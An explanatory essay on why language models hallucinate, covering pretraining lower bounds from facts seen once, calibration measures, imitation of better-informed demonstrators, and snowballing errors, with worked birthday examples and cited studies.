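# Why Language Models Hallucinate and What Assistant Training Has to Do with It

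## How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting text one small piece at a time. Some of what they write is fluent and specific but false, with nothing in the wording to warn the reader. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Newer models produce fewer hallucinations but still produce some. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in November 2026, the lowest rate on one benchmark of factual questions was 4.2% among models that got at least 45% of the questions right.

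*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open-source Chinese model, in May 2025. The model was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, who is not a prominent public figure. The prompt told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts the model never declined to answer, giving 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

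Several explanations of such answers compete, and they blame different stages in the making of the model.

### From raw text to a dialogue

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a run of tokens $w_1 \ldots w_n$, the network computes the probability of each possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats this until the text ends. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) until its predictions fit a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the Kalai paper, points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

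A base model given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday is" will probably continue with a day and a month, but the specific date is harder to predict. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, so the model puts most of the probability on one date. For Kalai, the probability may be spread over dozens of dates, and the model samples one of them. The resulting sentence is as well formed as the one about Einstein. If the model is given only the question, it may continue with another question instead of an answer, because web pages often list quiz questions one after another.

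*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two additions that turn this text predictor into a conversational system. A program alternates the user's text with the model's, and a role prompt, which the user does not see, opens the document by describing the part to play and usually giving some sample dialogue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early role prompt made up of fourteen conversations in which the assistant behaves helpfully. These additions change the document the model continues but leave its weights the same. The birthday question now appears in a transcript where a helpful, well-informed speaker replies to whatever comes up, so the most likely continuation is what that speaker would write next.

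Marks and colleagues call this speaker the Assistant and distinguish it from the network that writes its lines. This matters because a character can know things its author doesn't, as when a novelist who can't operate writes a surgeon's lines. Staying in character and telling the truth produce the same answer when a user asks for the capital of France, but they may produce different answers when the user asks for Kalai's birthday. The role alone doesn't determine the response in that case because, as Shanahan and colleagues note, a helpful and knowledgeable person would either know the answer or admit to not knowing it. Much depends on the sample dialogue. If the Assistant answers in every sample, continuing the pattern means giving an answer.

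Current chatbots use a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's text stops and the Assistant's begins. These markers are only text, so an experimenter can leave them out. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave the same multiple-choice questions to the same trained models in two forms. One was plain text ending in "Answer:". The other put the question in the user's turn and started the Assistant's turn with "Answer:". The weights were identical, so any difference in the results comes from the format.

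Supervised fine-tuning does change the network's weights. Developers collect pairs of a request and a good response, written by people or by other models, and train the network to reproduce the responses. Suppose one pair asks for the birthday of another little-known scientist, and the person writing the response has looked it up. Training makes that date more likely after that question. It may also make the network more likely to answer other questions about obscure birthdays with a date. Marks and colleagues would describe this second effect in terms of character, with each training pair serving as evidence about what sort of speaker would respond that way. A date given without hesitation suggests a speaker who knows such facts, while "I don't know" would suggest a different sort of speaker.

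In reinforcement learning, the network writes its own responses instead of copying example answers. Something scores the responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be an automatic check against the right answer or a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Suppose a check gives one point for the right date and nothing for anything else. If the network doesn't know the date, guessing "10 September" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. A network could learn to guess from this scoring alone, whatever role it plays.

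The version of DeepSeek-V3 that Kalai and colleagues used had been through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it ran inside a chat application. The three dates it gave therefore cannot show which stage produced them.

### What counts as a hallucination

Here, a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported and that the model presents as fact. The word also has an older, wider use. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or have no support in them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instructions or documents or with the answer's own logic. Kalai's three birthdays are factuality hallucinations, while a summary that gives the source of the Nile as "mountain ranges" when the document says "Great Lakes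 region" is a faithfulness hallucination.

The words "presents as fact" exclude answers that admit doubt, but not everyone defines hallucination this way. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things.

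Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". OpenAI's results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much abstention can affect the error rate. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The two models got about the same number right, but o4-mini made almost three times as many errors because it rarely abstained.

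Language models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig et al., 2024) tested this by asking a model each trivia question six times in a neutral format. The study classed the model as lacking the fact if all six answers were wrong and as having it if all six were right, and set aside the questions in between. It then repeated the questions the model had answered correctly all six times, with different text around them. Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the neutral format, but gave the Arctic fox after an instruction to be factual and precise. Across three models and two question sets, the models got 4% to 24% of the repeated questions wrong, with the highest rates when the prompt already contained other false answers. A prompt urging accuracy corrected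 9% to 51% of these errors, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors where the model lacked the fact.

Kim and colleagues use a more generous test. They try up to thirty paraphrases of a question, several instructions and five sampling settings, and count a single right answer as knowledge. On two fairly small models, 62% of the questions first answered wrongly passed this test and 36% failed it with no sign of doubt. Some of the passes are probably luck. For the median question that passed, only 17% of the paraphrases drew a right answer from one model and 13% from the other, and anyone who names thirty random dates has about an 8% chance of hitting a given birthday. When the researchers added an instruction that invited "I don't know", the share of questions that failed with no sign of doubt fell from 36% to 4%, nearly all because the models now expressed uncertainty.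 A question left this group if a model admitted doubt even once under any of the conditions, so the drop overstates how readily the models admit ignorance. Still, for most of the facts they lacked, the models could give an honest reply that the ordinary prompt did not elicit.

Shanahan and colleagues instead sort false answers into three kinds, by what the speaker seems to be doing. They deny that a dialogue system literally believes or intends anything, but they think it can play characters who do. The system may make something up. It may repeat a falsehood in good faith, as when a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final still names France as world champions. Or it may play a deceiver, such as a car dealer who lies to each buyer about things that buyer cannot check.

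One way to tell invented answers from good-faith errors and deception is to generate the answer many times. Invented answers vary in meaning from one sample to the next. Good-faith errors stay the same because the wrong information is stored in the model's weights. A deceiver's answers may also stay the same within one conversation, but they change when the question comes from someone who knows different things. By this test, DeepSeek-V3 was making up Kalai's birthday, though there were only three samples.

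The test has limits. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents models that give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they can produce the right one, and resampling would make such an error look like an honest false belief. Shanahan and colleagues also had base models in mind. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with assistant training often put nearly all their probability on one option in multiple-choice tasks. If the same happens with birthdays, a model could give the same invented date every time.

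### Calibration and three kinds of confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster, who does well if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

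$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions about birthdays. It gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets three right, then gives the other five with 60% confidence and also gets three right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second, so ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. If the model instead gave all ten answers 60% confidence, ECE would fall to zero, but the confidence figures would no longer distinguish one answer from another, so nobody could use them to decide when the model should abstain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that the result depends on the choice of bins, and that free-form answers often have no single confidence figure to bin.

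The formula also leaves open what "confidence" is, and the word has three meanings in this literature.

The first is the probability that the network assigns to its answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed from the question and the preceding tokens. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give the whole answer a probability of 0.36. This number is easy to interpret for a birthday in a fixed format, which has only one wording. When a fact has many wordings, the probability is split among them, so researchers instead sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups.

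A model can also state a confidence, such as "90%", when asked. The stated figure is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the probability the model assigns to its answer.

The third kind of confidence is tone, and it is the only kind most users see. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it gave a title, a university and a year without hedging. The title and the year were wrong.

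A model's stated confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, and the assertiveness of its tone agree poorly. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability in 30 models and found an average correlation across questions of only 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports tests in which stated confidence ran 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability of the answer's tokens. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues had GPT-4 judge political statements and found its explanations highly assertive even where its internal certainty was low. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same hedging phrase goes with quite different internal confidence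 on different sets of questions. It is also unsettled whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same, so one study can correctly find a model well calibrated while another correctly finds it badly overconfident.

### The hypothesis and its predictions

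The hypothesis under test is that assistant training and assistant prompts cause hallucination by leading the model to imitate a speaker who knows the answers. When a question goes beyond what the model learned in pretraining, it keeps writing as that speaker would. If asked for a date it doesn't know, for example, it gives one because the speaker would. A formal account of why imitating a better-informed speaker should produce guesses comes later. Huang and colleagues give a version of the hypothesis for fine-tuning, in which the example answers require more knowledge than the model has, and the usual method makes it complete every response without a chance to express uncertainty. The imitation hypothesis leads to three predictions.

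1. Switching the assistant role on should increase fabrication. With the weights held fixed, a role prompt or chat template should draw more invented birthdays than a plain page of text does. If the plain page draws just as many, the role is not the cause.
2. Errors should mirror the training answers. A model that learned from crisp, unhedged dates should invent crisp, unhedged dates, and one whose examples hedge on unfamiliar questions should hedge on them too, even when the facts available to both are the same.
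3. Error should fall when the training answers match the model's own knowledge. Take two copies of one base model and the same list of obscure birthdays. Train one copy on the dates that an annotator looked up, and the other on dates only where the base model already had them and on "I don't know" everywhere else. The second copy should invent fewer birthdays for people who were never on the list.

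## Errors that predate assistant training

A base model hasn't been trained to act as an assistant or rewarded for guessing, so if it invents birthdays, assistant training can't be the only cause of hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model which predicts its training text well must make some false statements, even if every sentence in that text is true. The proof doesn't depend on the network's design or assume a user, question or chat template.

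### A lower bound from facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala start with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working correctly, but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind will mostly write false ones, because most combinations of person, dish, place and day never happened. The bound covers only arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate on a given day, which no rule lets a reader work out from other facts. It doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, which a model can get right without having seen that pair of numbers.

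The proof assumes an idealised training set of $n$ independent documents, each with at most one statement, and all the statements are true. Some true facts are absent from this set. The missing mass is the probability that the next document states one of them.

Nobody can measure the missing mass directly, but an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing comes close. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once in the sample by $n$. If we remove a random document from the training set and search the rest for its fact, the search fails only if the fact appeared once, so the chance of failure is the number of such facts divided by $n$. The next document from the outside world is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so if a fifth of the training documents state a fact found nowhere else in the set, about a fifth of future documents will state a fact the model has never seen.

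Calibration then links the text to the model. Kalai and Vempala use the word for how often statements occur in text, which differs from how often answers are right. They group statements by the probability that the model gives them, and call the model calibrated if each group occurs as often in real text as in the model's output. Such a model has to spend about a fifth of its output on statements it has never seen, because real text does. It can't tell which of the unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that fifth is therefore false. In symbols, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

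$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\epsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\epsilon)}{n}}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen once, and $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ measures how far the model $g$ is from calibration with the real text $p$. True statements are at most $e^{-s}$ times as numerous as false ones, so a larger $s$ means that truth is rarer. For large training sets and facts like the one about the tuna sandwich, the last two terms are tiny. The bound can't be made much higher, because Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that repeats training facts most of the time, picks unseen statements at random the rest of the time, and makes false statements at a rate no higher than $\widehat{MF}$.

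The bound depends most on regularity, the assumption that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without the frequency condition, the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

The theory's claim about truth fails in some fields. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that chemistry makes some untested formulas far more plausible than others. They trained models on materials and gene-regulation data while varying the share of facts seen once. Models trained with a larger share of such facts correctly produced more results that first appeared after their knowledge cutoffs. So in a field with structure, a model assigns part of its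 probability for unseen statements to true ones. Birthdays have hardly any such structure, which makes them a good case for the theory.

The bound does little to explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Lawyers have been fined for citing court cases a chatbot made up, and early chatbots were notorious for citing articles that didn't exist. Kalai and Vempala note that real publications usually appear many times, in indexes, on CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Few of them are facts seen only once, so the bound doesn't predict that a model will invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as the cause instead, since a network has to store many kinds of facts besides titles.

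Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between facts seen only once in training and false output, using models small enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before, on facts from a film database. Each fact was a row listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once went from 0 to 100%, the share of generated rows that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It stopped there because the models also became less calibrated, and miscalibration lowers the minimum rate of false output that the theory predicts.

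Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training. False statements fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed at its earlier level. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples early in training reduced false statements by 8 to 10%. Late repetition increased them, so miscalibration permits a lower error rate without guaranteeing one.

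### From judging statements to writing them

The 2023 proof doesn't account for prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 and replaced the argument with a more general one. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that can't reliably judge validity will make errors when it writes statements of its own.

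Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid strings and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. In the judging task, half the items come from the training distribution $p$, which contains only valid strings, and half are errors picked uniformly from $\mathcal{E}$. Any base model $\hat p$ can serve as the judge: it labels a string valid if it gives the string a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Call the judge's error rate $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, for "Is-It-Valid", and the share of errors in the model's own writing $\mathrm{err}$. Then

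$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

To prove this, suppose the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the false strings. Each of these has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model writes them at least a fraction $a$ of the time. Suppose the judge also rejects valid strings that make up a fraction $b$ of real text. If the model is calibrated, about a fraction $b$ of its output also falls below the threshold. Valid strings make up very little of that output, at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest is false. The model's error rate is therefore at least about $a+b$. False and valid strings each make up half the test, so the judge's error rate is $(a+b)/2$, and the model's is at least about twice that.

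The remaining term, $\delta$, is the calibration gap, which is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that consist of strings above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small gap after pretraining. Suppose the probability of every string above the threshold is multiplied by the same factor, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. When the factor is one, the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to it has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in the factor would therefore improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such changes. A small $\delta$ is a weak condition, since even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it.

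The argument applies to any cause of misjudgement, not only missing facts. A model's design may also be poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, although the rule for counting letters is simple. Like other current models, it receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Errors in the training text cause further errors, which the proof leaves out by assuming clean data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, distinguishes one-off details, where errors are unavoidable, from recurring regularities such as grammar, where errors can be avoided.

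### The birthday example in numbers

For birthdays, the general inequality leads to a bound that one can compute. Each person has one correct date out of 365, chosen at random and independently of everyone else's. Each date has a single written form. The training text has $N$ entries, each pairing a question about someone's birthday with either the right date or "I don't know". The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of people whose date appears exactly once, divided by $N$. With probability at least 99%, every training method then gives a model with

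$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Suppose the text has 100 million birthday entries, and 20 million of them are for people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 0.2. The second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146, so a calibrated model answers at least 18.0% of questions with a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%. With only a million entries and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to 7.7%, because a smaller sample is weaker evidence about what is missing.

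A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. Suppose a model remembers every date in its training text and picks a random date for anyone else. About a fifth of new questions concern people who aren't in the text, and the model gets 364 out of 365 of those wrong, for an overall error rate of 19.9%. None of these errors concern the people mentioned once, but the number of such people indicates how many others are missing. A real network may also forget a date that it saw only once, which would raise the error rate.

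Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread, because the theorem uses the singleton rate, which is the number of people who appear once divided by the number of entries in the text, not by the number of people. If 20 people appear once and 80 appear ten times each, a fifth of the people appear once, but the text has 820 entries, so the singleton rate is 2.4%. If 20 people appear once and eight appear ten times each, the text has 100 entries and the rate is 20%, although 71% of the people appear once.

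The predicted error rate also assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them, so questions about Einstein are far more common than questions about Kalai. A user who asks mainly about little-known scientists will see an error rate much higher than 20% from the same model.

### When overconfidence appears during pretraining

The theorems apply to the end of training and don't show when a network starts to make things up. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this in a model with 44 million parameters, trained from scratch on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's unique name, birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current location. A program wrote the biographies from randomly chosen sentence patterns, and the researchers tested the model on wordings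 it had not seen for that person, so that it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. The data contained no dialogue, and so no examples of an assistant answering a user.

Learning went through three phases. First, the model briefly learned how common each attribute value was, such as how many people were born in Shanghai. Its performance then plateaued at the best level achievable from these overall frequencies alone, without information about any individual. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model started to connect names with attributes only after the plateau.

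Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. For these people, the best possible prediction was to give each value its overall frequency. The researchers measured the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value. If there are 100 equally common employers, a model that gives each 1% has a loss of 4.6. A model that puts 90% on a single employer, which is correct for only one person in a hundred, has a loss of about 6.8. A loss higher than the overall frequencies would produce therefore means that the model is favoring some values without grounds.

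This overconfidence appeared shortly after the flat stretch, when the model also began to learn facts about the people in the training data. As it learned to find a specific answer for a name in the data, it also began to give specific answers for names it hadn't seen. It was still less confident about unseen names, giving its top value a lower probability on average and spreading its probabilities more widely. The output probabilities therefore partly indicated whether a person was in the training data. Gradually increasing the number of people in the data made little difference to these measurements.

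This differs from the error that the bound describes, in which a calibrated model that knows nothing about a stranger spreads its probability widely and is wrong because it has to output one date. Zucchet and colleagues' model concentrated its probability more than the evidence justified. Facts seen only once can't explain this, because at the default settings the training data held about 32 biographies of each person. The strangers were outside the population the model trained on, and nothing in training had penalised overconfidence about them. A network of this size trained only on biographies may differ from a large model in many ways, and Zucchet and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. Even so, it shows that a network can become overconfident about unfamiliar people when its training data contains no assistant.

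Pretraining may also lead a model to make errors about facts it has learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model can follow a frequent association instead of a rarer one that fits the question better. They gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out, and asked which scientist it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little time to reason, chose the wrong scientist in 24% of 2,925 questions. In 61% of those errors, it answered correctly when asked about each of the two relevant facts separately. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the errors almost disappeared.

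The evidence that these errors come from pretraining is weaker than the evidence that they occur. Hu and colleagues could not inspect the training data. A simple preference for famous names doesn't fit their results, since models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. All the models they tested had already been through assistant training, so the experiment can't show at which stage the problem arose.

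### Abstention and the wording of guesses

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, which is consistent with the theorem because of the calibration gap, $\delta$. Suppose a more useful model gives the right date for everyone in its training text and says "I don't know" about everyone else, while the text always gives a date. If the singleton rate is 0.2, the model's replies match the text for about 80% of questions. All its replies are above the threshold, but those same replies make up only 80% of real text, so $\delta$ is 0.2. Subtracting $\delta$ from the singleton rate leaves a minimum error of zero.

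In the ordinary sense, this model is perfectly calibrated, since every date it gives with full confidence is correct. It is miscalibrated only as a predictor of text, because it writes "I don't know" where a real document would have a date. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is true of calibration to text, but it doesn't follow that a model with accurate confidence in its answers must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

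Pretraining discourages this behaviour, because a model's loss rises whenever it gives a low probability to the words that come next in the text. The strength of the effect depends on how often the text admits ignorance. If nine in ten passages about obscure people's birthdays said that the date was unknown, a model that predicted such passages well would usually say the same about someone unfamiliar. Kalai and Vempala remark in a footnote that a sentence is unlikely to break off with "I have no idea", because training text lacks such retractions. They give no count, but the remark is plausible, because people who know a scientist's birthday may put it in an obituary or a biography, while those who don't rarely write a page to say so.

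The bound's categories are correct, incorrect and "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hedges, omitted details and questions back to the user. A wrong date counts as an error however it is worded, so the bound can explain why a base model gives wrong birthdays but not why it presents them as established facts. The model's probabilities may fully reflect its uncertainty, as with Kalai's birthday, but its sentence follows the pattern of birthday sentences in the training text, most of which came from people who knew the date.

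## Copying a better-informed speaker

A model that learns to write like well-informed people picks up their wording but not the information they relied on. Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) argues that this mismatch is enough to make a model confidently invent facts, even if every answer it copied was true. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which developers collect demonstrations of a task and adjust the model to make those demonstrations as probable as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers is one case.

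### Guessing what the speaker knew

Call the question $q$, the demonstrator's response $a$, and the demonstrator's extra information $h$. For Kalai's birthday, $h$ might be a date in a university file. The response depends on both $q$ and $h$, but the model has only $q$, so a perfect imitator averages over everything that $h$ might have been:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_h P(a \mid q, h)\,P(h \mid q)$$

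Drawing a response from this distribution gives the same results as drawing a value of $h$ from $P(h \mid q)$ and then responding as a demonstrator with that information would. The model might in effect draw 10 September and then write like a person who has just read that date in the file and has no reason to hedge. The network need not carry out these two steps, since the formula describes only its output. A reader of the output can't tell a drawn date from a remembered one, which Gao considers the worst part of the problem.

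The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any perfect imitator. Its predictions depend on how the demonstrators behave. For one possible value of $h$, the demonstrator doesn't know the answer and responds "I don't know". The model will also give that response at the same rate as the demonstrators would, however little information it has itself.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the same averaging result for agents that act in simulated environments. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the agent would have to find by trial and error. The other three open freely. One gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and the arrangement changes every time. A teacher who can see the arrangement always takes the door with the reward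 of 2. A student who can't see it learns to pick one of the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3. The student would do better to learn the code, but the teacher never uses the first door, so the student never sees it opened.

Well-informed demonstrators also rarely abstain, though abstaining is the best response for a model without the fact. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a similar problem for a fruit-picking robot that learns from people, who never demonstrate how to find out what they already know. Copying is harmless when the teacher's extra information doesn't change what the teacher does, a condition that the robotics paper *RAIL* (2026) states formally. It is also harmless when the model has already stored the fact, because the demonstrator's file then adds nothing.

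Gao also considers a model that knows more than its demonstrators. If they stop to look something up, the model will look it up too, then ignore what it found so that its decision is no better than theirs. One model can have both problems, on different subjects. The argument also applies when the model and the demonstrator have the same information. If a demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic uses a calculator only for hard sums, a model that copies this habit but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely.

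Gao counts prompting as imitation too. A base model that continues a transcript is copying whoever wrote similar text, and those writers also had information that the model lacks. By this argument, we should expect a model to invent answers wherever it copies a better-informed speaker, whether or not it has had assistant training, which matters only because it changes who that speaker is.

### A hundred questions

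Suppose demonstrators answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and say "I don't know" to the other 10. The model has stored the answers to 50 of the 90. It lacks the answers to the remaining 50 questions, and it can't distinguish the 40 that the demonstrators answered from the 10 they didn't.

For any of these unfamiliar questions, the chance that the demonstrators answered is 40 in 50, or 80%. A perfect imitator therefore guesses on about 40 of them and declines about 10. If a tenth of the guesses are right, the results are as follows.

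| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Model that copies them | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| Model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The copying model abstains exactly as often as the demonstrators, but mostly on the wrong questions. Its 10 abstentions are spread randomly across 50 questions, so about 8 are on questions the demonstrators could answer. It invents answers to about 8 of the 10 questions the demonstrators declined.

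A model that could tell which questions people find hard would decline those 10 and still guess on the other 40, so the totals would stay the same. The errors come from guessing on questions that the demonstrators can answer but the model can't. If the demonstrators did more research and answered 95 questions instead of 90, the model would make five more guesses and, on average, 4.5 more errors. The one-in-ten success rate for guesses is arbitrary, and for birthdays it would be far lower.

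### How a guess becomes evidence

Once the model has written a date, that date is part of the text it continues. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse the consequences using a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model that watches many rounds learns to predict, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

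Now the model has to choose a box without the expert's information about where the prize is. It copies the expert by picking one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, when the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

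$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action the model chose without knowing the hidden fact $\theta$. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ measures how strongly the action indicates $\theta$, and it belongs in the calculation only if whoever acted knew $\theta$. The model can still learn from the consequences of its action, through $o$.

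A slot machine with five arms is a second example of the damage the extra factor can do. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls an arm and wins nothing. This result should divide the odds that the arm is the best one by three. But a model that counts its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, so the loss doubles them. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of updating. The model that counted its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs, while the model that treated them as interventions moved towards the best arm in all three.

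In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions, but an ordinary language model processes both in the same way. After it has written that Kalai was born on 10 September, the text resembles the work of someone who knows about Kalai's life, and such a person would give more details just as confidently. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the rest of the conversation is informative. If the user has pasted in a biography, for instance, the model has little left to infer from its own words.

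A model can't learn the remedy from recorded demonstrations, because the method requires an expert who responds to the situation the model's own choice created. If the model's date differs from the recorded one, the record doesn't show what the expert would have written next, and more records of the same kind don't help. The remedy also wouldn't stop the first guess. A model that treats its choice as an intervention still opens a box at random, but it remains unsure what is inside.

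Early experiments with chatbots found errors that build on one another in this way. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over 95% of the responses began with yes or no, and every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims when the researchers presented them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

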